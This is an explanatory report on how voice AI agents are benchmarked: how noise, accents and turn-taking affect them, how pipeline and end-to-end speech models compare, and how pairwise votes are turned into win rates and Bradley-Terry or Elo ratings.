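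The margin is also 12 or 13 points for the other comparisons. OpenAI's 14-point loss from turn-taking exceeds it, but not after the correction. Google's 11-point loss from turn-taking and OpenAI's 11-point loss from accents fall just short. However, this calculation treats calls in different conditions as unrelated, even though they involve the same tasks. Matching them by task would probably narrow the margin, so the 11-point losses may well be real.

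Ray and colleagues matched the tasks when comparing clean and realistic conditions, and ran each condition twice. Over the two runs, Google's and xAI's agents each lost 13 points under realistic conditions, and OpenAI's lost 25. All three losses were statistically significant, though xAI's only just (p = 0.044).

Scores also varied between repeated runs under identical conditions. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the shop tasks in the published clean run but 67.5% over both runs, which implies about 64% in the other. That seven-point difference is larger than the four points the agent lost to noise. No agent's loss from noise is large enough to rule out chance.

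Noise may still harm voice agents. The background noise in *τ-Voice* stays at an SNR of around 15 dB, in the mildest of the far-field leaderboard's three noise ranges, and only the sudden sounds are louder. Compared with that mildest range, the recognisers on the leaderboard made twice as many errors at 8 to 12 dB and four times as many below 6 dB. *τ-Voice* doesn't show how the agents would do in a loud bar, but Ray and colleagues have released the software, so another team could lower the SNR and find out.

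The contrast between xAI's and Google's agents is also uncertain. Accents lowered one agent's score by 17.5 points more than the other's, but the margin of error for this gap is about 18 points, which is larger than the margin for either drop alone. Matching the results by task would probably narrow it as well.

The "accents" condition also changes more than accents. Its voices are synthetic, and the instructions for making them specify a Bengali speaker who sounds far away, a Sichuanese speaker who talks fast, and a Marathi speaker with faint room noise behind her. If the calls are divided evenly, each voice is used in about 23 of the 114 tasks, so one voice that xAI's agent handles poorly could account for much of the drop.

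The separate losses from noise, accents and turn-taking don't sum to the loss in the realistic condition, which combines all three. Google's agent lost a total of 19 tasks in the separate tests and 17 in the realistic condition, and OpenAI's lost 34 and 30. xAI's lost 19, after subtracting the four tasks it gained, but only 11 in the realistic condition, where it completed ten more tasks than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensate for the effect of accents. It is hard to see how noise would help, and chance is a simpler explanation. The predicted total combines four uncertain scores, so for xAI's agent it could differ from the realistic result by about 25 points by chance alone. The test is too small to show whether the effects add up, so the separate losses are not a reliable way to predict how an agent will handle an accented caller on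 a noisy street.

### Newer agents

Voice agents have improved quickly since this experiment. Ray and colleagues report on the blog of Sierra, the company that developed *τ-Voice*, that the best overall score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons before it answers, achieved the 67% score. xAI's earlier agent had scored 38% in the realistic condition.

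However, the same Grok model scored only 52.1% when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the test, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 37.7%. The 15-point gap between Grok's two results is larger than most of the effects of noise, accents and turn-taking in the original experiment. Different voices may partly explain the gap, since Sierra keeps its official voices private and gives other testers a program that generates similar ones. Scores from the two organisations shouldn't be compared with each other.

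Newer models have since replaced these as well. In September, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reported that Google's latest model was narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index of speech models. A month later, Riley (2026) reported in *SiliconANGLE* that Grok Voice 3.0 had overtaken both companies' models. A higher overall score could come from better reasoning, better hearing or both. Repeating the tests of noise, accents and turn-taking on these models would show whether their scores also fall less when the audio gets worse.

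## Is a model that hears audio directly more robust than one that reads a transcript?

Neither design is more robust in general. In tests from the first half of 2026, end-to-end models coped better with accented callers, and the strongest of them made better use of tone and background sound. Pipelines coped better with background chatter in one test and usually kept long conversations more coherent. On short requests to software tools, the two designs did about equally well.

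The case for end-to-end models is that a transcript leaves out tone, background sound and the recogniser's uncertainty about the words. If the recogniser can't distinguish "last train" from "fast train", it outputs one of them without marking it as a guess. An end-to-end model still has the audio, and could in principle use the rest of the question to work out which was said.

Pipelines can also benefit from what a transcript leaves out, because that includes background noise such as the running tap. If the recogniser gets the words right, the language model receives the same text as it would from a quiet room. Chen and colleagues suggest that this filtering is why their pipeline coped slightly better with noise and echoes than the end-to-end models in *VoiceBench*. A pipeline can also use any text model, and the best text models have been well ahead of voice models, as GPT-5 was on the *τ-Voice*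 tasks.

### Typed and spoken requests

*VoiceBench* gave most systems the same requests as text and as speech. The scores below are averages out of 100 over its eight sets. (The final version of the benchmark added a set of reasoning questions, so the totals differ slightly from those of 2024.)

| System | Design | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and GPT-4o | Pipeline | 89.75 | 87.23 | 2.52 |
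| GPT-4o Audio | End-to-end | – | 86.14 | – |
| Whisper and Llama | Pipeline | 81.84 | 76.77 | 5.07 |
| Qwen2-Audio | End-to-end | 63.49 | 55.26 | 8.23 |
| DiVA | End-to-end | 79.14 | 55.22 | 23.92 |
| LLaMA-Omni | End-to-end | 72.64 | 38.96 | 33.68 |
| VITA | End-to-end | 74.46 | 36.31 | 38.15 |

Among 2024 models, pipelines scored more than 20 points higher than the open end-to-end models, but only one point higher than OpenAI's commercial end-to-end model.

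Qwen2-Audio shows that a low WER doesn't guarantee good answers. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, its WER was 1.6%, slightly better than Whisper's 1.8%, yet it scored 21.5 points lower than the Whisper and Llama pipeline on spoken requests. Most of this difference came from its weaker language model, since Qwen2-Audio was already 18.4 points behind when both systems received the requests as text.

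LLaMA-Omni is a fairer test of the end-to-end design because it uses the same versions of Whisper and Llama as the pipeline. It scored 9 points lower than the pipeline on text and 38 points lower on speech. Chen and colleagues attribute the text gap to LLaMA-Omni's further training. The worst losses were on multiple-choice questions that took about 20 seconds to read aloud. On one set of these questions, LLaMA-Omni fell from 79% with text to 27% with speech, close to guessing, while the pipeline fell from 82% to 73%. LLaMA-Omni also refused 98% of harmful requests in text but only 11% in speech. The pipeline recovered the words from the same recordings using the same encoder, so LLaMA-Omni's problem must lie in how it connects the encoder to the language model, or in how its developers trained that connection.

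### What the speech encoder explains

Chen and colleagues conclude that a system's robustness depends largely on its speech encoder, because the systems with Whisper encoders reacted similarly to changes in the sound. But LLaMA-Omni's result shows that a good encoder can keep a score from falling quickly as the sound gets worse without making the score high to begin with.

The encoder also doesn't explain how systems cope with slips of the tongue. Four of the systems use the same large version of Whisper, and they lost similar shares of their answer quality, between 14% and 20%, when the speaker mispronounced words. But when the speaker corrected themselves, the pipeline lost 3%, DiVA 6%, Qwen2-Audio 10% and LLaMA-Omni 18%. Handling self-corrections depends more on the language model than on the encoder.

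### Which words are wrong?

WER can also be a poor guide to answer quality within a single design. In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, answers varied widely in quality at the same WER, and two later studies help explain why.

Many transcription errors don't affect a model's final answer. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) replaced the large version of Whisper in a pipeline with a small one that makes considerably more errors. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points on three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and answering common-sense questions. A news story contains many clues to its topic, so losing a few words rarely matters.

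Other errors change the meaning of the request. In Jung and Choi's *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (2026), one wrong character turned a Korean question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about "the first dynasty". Small errors are especially harmful in Korean because many words are built from single syllables with their own meanings. The language model gave the expected answer for 53% of the 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, compared with 73% of the full set of questions when it received them as text.

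Counting errors only in the important words gives a better guide to whether a system will complete its task. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pipelines on simulated customer calls and measured how accurately each transcribed names, dates and confirmation codes. This accuracy correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks the pipeline completed. Seven pipelines is a small sample. Developers may also pair good recognisers with good language models, so better transcription probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

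### The same language model with and without a transcript

Comparing a pipeline with an end-to-end model usually means comparing two language models as well. Billa avoided this by pairing Whisper with the language model inside each of three open end-to-end models. The study also defines when a transcript should be enough:

acoustic surplus = I(audio; answer) − I(transcript; answer)

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news story, because the words are enough to identify it, and larger for sarcasm. Billa predicted that when the surplus is close to zero, an end-to-end model and its matching pipeline should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

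Ultravox, which is built on Llama, came close to this. On news topics, its agreement with its matching pipeline was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When both were wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong topics 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own pipeline, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on the tasks that can be done from the words alone.

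Billa then examined the two models' internal numbers and found that both form something like a transcript. Removing the directions in these numbers that predict the text reduced Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 83% to zero, while removing as many random directions reduced it only to 79%. If an end-to-end model relies on an internal transcript, it can get words wrong just as a recogniser does.

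An end-to-end model, which hears audio directly, may mishear more in noise than a model that reads a transcript. Billa mixed several background voices into the speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. A pipeline in which Qwen2.5 read Whisper's transcripts lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points across the tasks, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on film reviews and common-sense questions. On film reviews, Google's end-to-end model Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.0 points higher than the pipeline in clean audio but 5.6 points lower in the noise.

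Jung and Choi, by contrast, found that the end-to-end model held up better in noise. A synthetic voice read 1,500 questions in Korean, each accompanied by a written passage containing the answer. The pipeline used Whisper to transcribe the questions and Qwen2.5-7B to answer them. The end-to-end model, Qwen2.5-Omni, is built on the same language model. The researchers scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Between clean speech and very heavy noise (an SNR of −10 dB), the pipeline's score fell from 0.813 to 0.518 and the end-to-end model's from 0.850 to 0.630.

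Better hearing doesn't explain all of this lead. The pipeline's language model scored only 0.819 when given the original questions as text, with no recognition errors, so Qwen2.5-Omni's further training probably made it better at these questions. But noise also lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score less, by 26% of its clean score compared with 36% for the pipeline.

The two studies differ in language, noise and task, any of which could explain their conflicting results. Whisper's training data is mostly English, so its Korean transcripts are less reliable. The written passage may also help an end-to-end model match an unclear sound to a likely word, whereas the pipeline's recogniser is not given the passage. Both studies used synthetic speech, and Jung and Choi tested only one end-to-end model.

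A stronger language model doesn't solve the pipeline's problem in heavy noise. Chen and colleagues took the GPT-4o pipeline's small gap as a sign that better language models tolerate recognition errors better. But when Jung and Choi gave four language models the same transcripts of speech at −10 dB, the models kept between 63% and 71% of their scores on text, and the weakest model kept the largest share. Telling the models that the transcript might contain errors made almost no difference to the two largest and made the other two slightly worse. Once the recogniser has replaced "Qing" with "first", the transcript contains little to suggest what the speaker said.

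### When the words are not enough

*Audio MultiChallenge* compares models that received audio of unscripted human conversations with several text models that received Whisper's transcripts. Gosai and colleagues scored the 385 ordinary conversations separately from the 67 with sound cues or interruptions.

| Model | Ordinary, audio | Ordinary, transcript | Sound cues or interruptions, audio | Sound cues or interruptions, transcript |
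|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.58% | 49.87% | 49.25% | 34.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.53% | 45.19% | 43.28% | 32.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 41.56% | 45.71% | 31.34% | 31.34% |
| GPT-5 | – | 51.17% | – | 35.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 39.22% | – | 25.37% |
| GPT-4o (audio version for audio) | 27.27% | 28.57% | 14.93% | 23.88% |

On the ordinary conversations, Gemini 3 Pro passed 22 fewer tasks with transcripts than with audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 9 fewer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 16 more. Gosai and colleagues suggest that newer Gemini models have had more training on audio. That may be true of Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with transcripts while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same generation, did better. Chance might explain the difference, since only Gemini 3 Pro's drop would be statistically significant if each model's two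 sets of results had a correlation of 0.6, as assumed earlier for GPT Realtime.

The GPT-5 pipeline beat every end-to-end model except Gemini 3 Pro. A strong text model can therefore make up for much of the information lost in transcription, at least when the speech is clear enough to transcribe.

On the 67 other conversations, Gemini 3 Pro passed 33 tasks with audio and 23 with transcripts. A model can pass some tasks without the audio because the words hint at what is missing. In one conversation, a cat meows while the speaker is asking about a video game. The speaker breaks off to talk to "Mochi" and later asks whether Mochi needs a vaccine for cats or one for dogs. The transcript leaves out the meow, but it shows that Mochi is probably a pet, and a language model can guess that Mochi is a cat. Gosai and colleagues think that models infer other cues, especially emotions, in a similar way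 from what people say before and after. Also, only 42 of the 67 tasks depend on a sound or tone of voice. The other 25 contain interruptions or side conversations. A transcript usually includes those words, so the language model can work out that "I'll be there in just a minute" was meant for someone else.

Access to the sound also doesn't help a model that can't interpret it. GPT-4o passed 16 of these tasks from transcripts, while its audio version passed only 10 with the sound. Billa found a similar result when testing models on recognizing emotions in scenes from the television series *Friends*. A pipeline named the right emotion 51.8% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 51.9%, while three open end-to-end models scored between 30% and 44%. Gemini was clearly better at detecting sarcasm, with 68.1% against the pipeline's 60.0%. The last layers of the two open models that Billa examined still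 contained information about pitch and loudness, but removing it lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotions by only three points. Billa concludes that these models need training that rewards them for using such cues, for example on pairs of recordings of the same words spoken sincerely and sarcastically.

### Speaking the answer

An end-to-end model can also do worse when it replies in speech rather than text. Gosai and colleagues tested four models that can answer the same spoken conversation either way. The models passed an average of 19.36% of tasks when they replied in text and 16.76% when they replied in speech. The input was identical and the judge model scored only the words of each reply, so the gap can't be due to mishearing or to the sound of the voice. A pipeline avoids this problem because its language model writes text and separate software reads it aloud.

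The effect can be much larger over a long conversation. *The Context Trap* (Tam, Chang and Chen, 2026) tested open models on 500 dialogues in which a sales assistant moves from small talk to a task such as booking a restaurant. Each model ran both end-to-end and as the language model in a pipeline. A judge model then rated transcripts of the replies for naturalness, from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 68.2 end-to-end and 82.7 in a pipeline, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 28.9 end-to-end and 73.7 in a pipeline. The smaller version's end-to-end score fell from 51.4 to 23.9 within seven turns as its replies became generic and repetitive, although its voice quality stayed high.

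MiMo-Audio was an exception to the decline, scoring 71.1 end-to-end and 66.0 in a pipeline, but it still misunderstood the user more often without a transcript. Tam and colleagues changed both the input and the output, so their results can't show which change caused the decline.

### Tool requests and customer calls

Many commercial voice agents have to turn spoken requests into precise instructions for other software. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 313 such requests, using text-to-speech software to read them in six voices. Each model received the requests as the original text, as audio, and as a transcript from OpenAI's recogniser.

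| Model | Original text | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The choice of model affected scores far more than the choice between audio and transcript, which changed them by at most 1.5 points. When a model succeeded with text but failed with audio, the most common error was a wrong detail, such as a misheard name, in an otherwise correct instruction. Vague wording lowered scores more than speech did. Qwen3-Omni lost 24.6 points when the researchers made the written requests more ambiguous.

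End-to-end models can get exact details wrong even when they identify the general request correctly. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a model identified the request in a noisy command but filled in "rock" where the speaker had said "rap", a word that a correct transcript would have preserved.

Tests using whole phone calls showed a clearer difference in robustness. Bogavelli and colleagues ran 12 agents through simulated calls to an airline, a hospital's personnel department and an IT help desk. Seven were pipelines, three were end-to-end models that reply in speech, and two took in audio directly but used separate software to speak. On clean calls, the pipelines completed an average of 51% of tasks and the end-to-end models 52%. The researchers then repeated 90 of the 213 scenarios with a French accent, café noise, or both.

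| Change to the caller's audio | Pipelines | End-to-end models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
| Café noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

The two groups started with about the same score, so a low starting score can't explain why the end-to-end models lost less. But the agents used different language models and recognisers. The pipelines also varied a great deal, and the two most robust behaved much like end-to-end models. Some pipelines failed to respond when callers gave short answers or spelled something out, so part of their loss may come from the software that decides when a caller has finished speaking.

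A pipeline still had the highest overall accuracy on clean calls, passing 50% of attempts compared with 47% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, a difference well within the margin of error. To pass, a system had to complete the task, follow company policy and speak the details correctly. The pipeline's replies were slower, though. The three most accurate pipelines took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to consult other software, which is a long delay in a phone call.

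The current evidence therefore favours end-to-end models for customers with accents on a noisy line, despite Billa's results with background voices. The test used one synthetic accent and only three end-to-end models. Developers have since released stronger ones, such as Grok Voice 3.0. A high score for a new voice model doesn't settle the comparison, because pipelines also improve whenever a better recogniser or text model comes out.

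## How do pairwise votes become a win rate or a rating?

Many rankings of voice models, including those of *Voice Showdown* and the *Speech Agent Arena*, are based on people's votes between two models. Evaluators use such votes when a request has no single correct answer, such as when someone asks an assistant to cheer them up after a failed exam. Listeners who score replies to such a request may use the scale differently, so that one listener's 7 out of 10 is another's 5.

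*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known website of this kind, since renamed LMArena and then Arena. The researchers chose pairwise votes because it is hard to make thousands of users follow one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The site compares written answers, but the same mathematics works for spoken ones.

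A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether either answer was good, unless the voter can choose an option like "both are bad".

### A win rate depends on the opponents

The simplest summary of the votes is the win rate, which usually counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Some tests compare every model with one fixed baseline. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) did this with three versions of a language model that differed only in their training data. Each version answered 500 difficult requests, and a judge model compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. A win rate of 49.9% means that the version was about as good as Llama 3.1 8B, not that half its answers were good. All three win rates would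 be lower against a stronger baseline.

Other tests pair each model with several opponents. The speech company Inworld did this for text-to-speech voices in its *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025). About 20 people typed in text, heard two randomly chosen systems read it, and voted for the one they preferred. ElevenLabs won 64% of its votes against Cartesia but only 41% against Inworld's larger model, TTS-1-Max, so its win rate depended on the opponent.

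Averaging over the pool doesn't remove the problem, because some systems meet weak opponents more often. OpenAI's voice had the higher overall win rate, with 83 of 166 votes (50.0%) against 89 of 181 (49.2%) for ElevenLabs. But OpenAI faced Cartesia, the weakest system, in 52 votes and TTS-1-Max, the strongest, in only 28, while ElevenLabs faced them in 42 and 44. If all four opponents count equally, ElevenLabs has the higher win rate, at 49.5% against 48.5%.

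### From votes to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, takes the strength of the opponents into account. It gives each competitor a strength ξ and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths, through the logistic formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

If the strengths are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. As A's lead grows, the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it. Multiplying the top and bottom by e^ξ_A, and writing π for e^ξ, gives a simpler form:

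P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds that A beats B are therefore π_A to π_B, which means that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, A should beat C four times for every loss, even if voters have never compared A and C directly.

Many arenas convert these strengths to the scale of chess ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. One unit of ξ becomes 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, which gives

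P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25) = 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1,200 has no meaning outside its own leaderboard. Arenas often add 1,000 to every score, which *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls purely cosmetic.

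### Three models by hand

Suppose that listeners compare three invented models, with 60 votes for each pair.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 43–17 | 40–20 |
| B against C | 43–17 | 40–20 |
| A against C | 45–15 | 48–12 |

In total, A won 88 votes, B won 60 and C won 32. The usual method picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. For the Bradley-Terry model, these are the strengths at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition:

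A: 60 × 4/6 + 60 × 4/5 = 40 + 48 = 88

B: 60 × 2/6 + 60 × 2/3 = 20 + 40 = 60

C: 60 × 1/5 + 60 × 1/3 = 12 + 20 = 32

On the Elo scale, doubling a model's strength adds 400 × log₁₀ 2 = 120 points. If C is set at 1,000, B has 1,120 and A has 1,241. The fit reproduces the win totals but not the exact result for each pair. It predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A won only 75% of those votes.

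A rating has an advantage over a win rate when some pairs of models meet more often than others. If B met C three times as often and kept beating it at the fitted odds, B's win rate would rise from 50% to 58%, but its rating would stay the same.

The method can compare two groups of models only if some votes are between a model from one group and a model from the other. A model that has never lost also has no finite rating, because a higher rating always fits its record better.

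### All the votes at once, or one at a time

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes together. The original Elo system goes through them one by one and adjusts both ratings after each:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets how much one vote can change a rating. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken conversation, starts every model at 1,000 and uses K = 4. When two models with equal ratings meet, the winner gains two points and the loser drops two.

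With this method, the order of the votes matters. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings, then A wins the first five votes and B wins the last five. With K = 32, A finishes 50 points behind B, because its late losses count more than its early wins. Fitting all ten votes at once would give them equal ratings. With K = 4, the gap is only about one point, so Du and colleagues' choice of K = 4 largely avoids this problem. However, it also makes ratings move away from 1,000 slowly. The AI models' overall ratings from human listeners ranged only from 938 to 1,049, and the spread might have been wider with more votes.

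LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that the site was replacing Elo updates with a Bradley-Terry fit because a released AI model usually stays the same. Elo updates give recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. Until then, the site's operators had shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the resulting Elo scores to cancel the effect of vote order. The new method also required them to rate different versions of a model separately. Two versions of GPT-4 that they had treated as one were 49 points apart.

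Fitting all votes at once, as Bradley-Terry does, is better than Elo in some respects and worse in others. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) applied four ranking methods to about 245,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. When one model beat a second and the second beat a third, Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo was better at predicting held-back votes, scoring 0.90 out of 1 against 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. Elo was also the most sensitive of the four methods to its settings. On a smaller dataset where all models had been compared about equally often, the methods predicted votes almost equally well, so the choice of method matters most when some models are compared much more often than others.

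### How many votes are enough?

Even with a fair schedule, a small number of votes can produce a winner by luck. For a win rate p based on n votes, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model wins 55% of 100 votes, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so its true win rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is 3.1 points and the range is 52% to 58%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. On the Elo scale, a 55% win rate is a lead of 35 points, but with 100 votes the true difference could be from a deficit of 33 points to a lead of 106.

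Inworld's test had 433 votes, which sounds like plenty, but they were spread over ten pairs of voices, with 28 to 52 votes each. These are the results for TTS-1-Max, with margins calculated from the published counts:

| TTS-1-Max against | Votes won | Win rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 26 of 44 | 59.1% | 45% to 74% |
| Cartesia | 28 of 46 | 60.9% | 47% to 75% |
| OpenAI | 17 of 28 | 60.7% | 43% to 79% |
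| TTS-1 (Inworld's smaller model) | 26 of 47 | 55.3% | 41% to 70% |

All four ranges include 50%, so none of these wins is statistically significant. The same is true of the other six pairs. Even ElevenLabs' 27 wins in 42 votes against Cartesia fall just short of significance.

Combining the pairs gives a clearer result. TTS-1-Max won 71 of its 118 votes against the three other companies (60%, ±9 percentage points), and Cartesia won 68 of its 178 votes (38%, ±7). A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes, with the average set at 1,000, gives TTS-1-Max 1,050 points, TTS-1 1,028, ElevenLabs 997, OpenAI 993 and Cartesia 932. The votes suggest that TTS-1-Max is better than its competitors as a group and that Cartesia's voice was the least popular. They aren't enough to rank the others, and the four-point difference between ElevenLabs and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful.

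Even these combined margins are probably too small. The formula treats every vote as independent, but the 20 or so annotators averaged about 22 votes each, and someone who dislikes a particular voice will vote against it repeatedly. The company was also testing its own product.

Since November 2025, Arena's leaderboard has shown this uncertainty as a range of ranks next to each model's position. LMArena explains that a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. A model in third place might have a range of 2 to 5. These ranges are cautious because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the ratings is significant. For example, if two independent ratings each have a margin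 of 20 points, a gap of about 28 is significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 40.

### Ties and cycles

Chatbot Arena's operators extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties by counting each one as half a win and half a loss. This is simple but discards information. A model with 10 wins, 10 losses and 80 ties gets the same 50% win rate as one with 50 wins and 50 losses, although listeners could hardly tell the first model from its opponents and had clear preferences about the second. If "both are bad" also counts as a tie, two useless answers affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones.

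Some models treat a tie as an outcome of its own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe one by Rao and Kupper from 1967, in which the judge can't separate two competitors whose performances differ by less than a threshold. It adds a number ν, which is at least 1, to the formula:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

If two models are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 1 / 2.5 = 40% of the votes and the other 20% are ties. When ν is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Ameli and colleagues found that using a single threshold for all pairs fitted Chatbot Arena's votes poorly, with errors of more than 10% for ties. Letting the threshold vary by pair cut those errors to about a hundredth.

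No tie rule can fix a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins is by 60 votes to 40, every model has 100 wins and 100 losses. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual splits were all 60 to 40. Any ranking by a single number has this limitation, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

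Cycles can arise when models have different strengths. One voice assistant might be warm but slow, another fast but curt, and a third accurate but dull, and listeners might weigh these qualities differently depending on the pair. Daynauth and colleagues tested their two sets of votes on text models for such inconsistencies and found no more than chance would explain. Cycles therefore seem to be a minor problem for text, but the same may not hold for speech.

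A rating can also mislead if the mix of requests changes over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with most early votes on one kind and most later votes on the other. One model, for example, beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed, because the retired model's old results no longer described how it would do on the new tasks.

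### Position, length and formatting

Voters may also respond to things other than the quality of an answer, such as which one appears first or how long it is. Ratings can correct for this with an extra term. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the difference in style, z, to the difference in strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz))

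For length, they divide the difference by the total:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. z is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words. The computer estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If γ were 0.5 and one of two equally strong models gave an answer three times as long as the other's, z would be 0.5 and the longer answer would win about 56% of the time. The published rating leaves out the γz term, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

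Li and colleagues also controlled for the number of headings, bold text elements and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With all these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

The correction assumes that length is not part of quality. Suppose one assistant answers the question about the last train with a time, and another adds that the train leaves from a different platform tonight. The second answer is longer and also better. If a model often wins because its answers contain such useful details, the correction can remove credit for some of those wins and lower the model's rating unfairly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. They suggest randomised trials, which could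 show people longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

The effect of style on votes can also depend on the kind of request. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena turned off style control by default in August 2025 for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

Controlling for position is easier to justify, since the side of the screen an answer appears on has nothing to do with its quality. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, and it added a term for each bias.

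It is harder to decide whether to control for loading time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking of text models that controls for it along with length and formatting. That makes sense if a busy server causes the delay, but a slow reply is worse on a phone call, and controlling for it would hide a real fault. Operators of voice arenas therefore have to decide separately which features of a spoken answer to control for.

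### Private tests and published scores

A correct formula can still give misleading ratings if companies choose which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Most of the study's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

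The best of several versions' scores tends to be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If every rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

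The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

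LMArena's estimate is plausible if it covers only luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high. But the versions a company tests are not equally good, and the company can also pick the one that voters on this site like best. New votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers it a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are instead adapting their models to the site.

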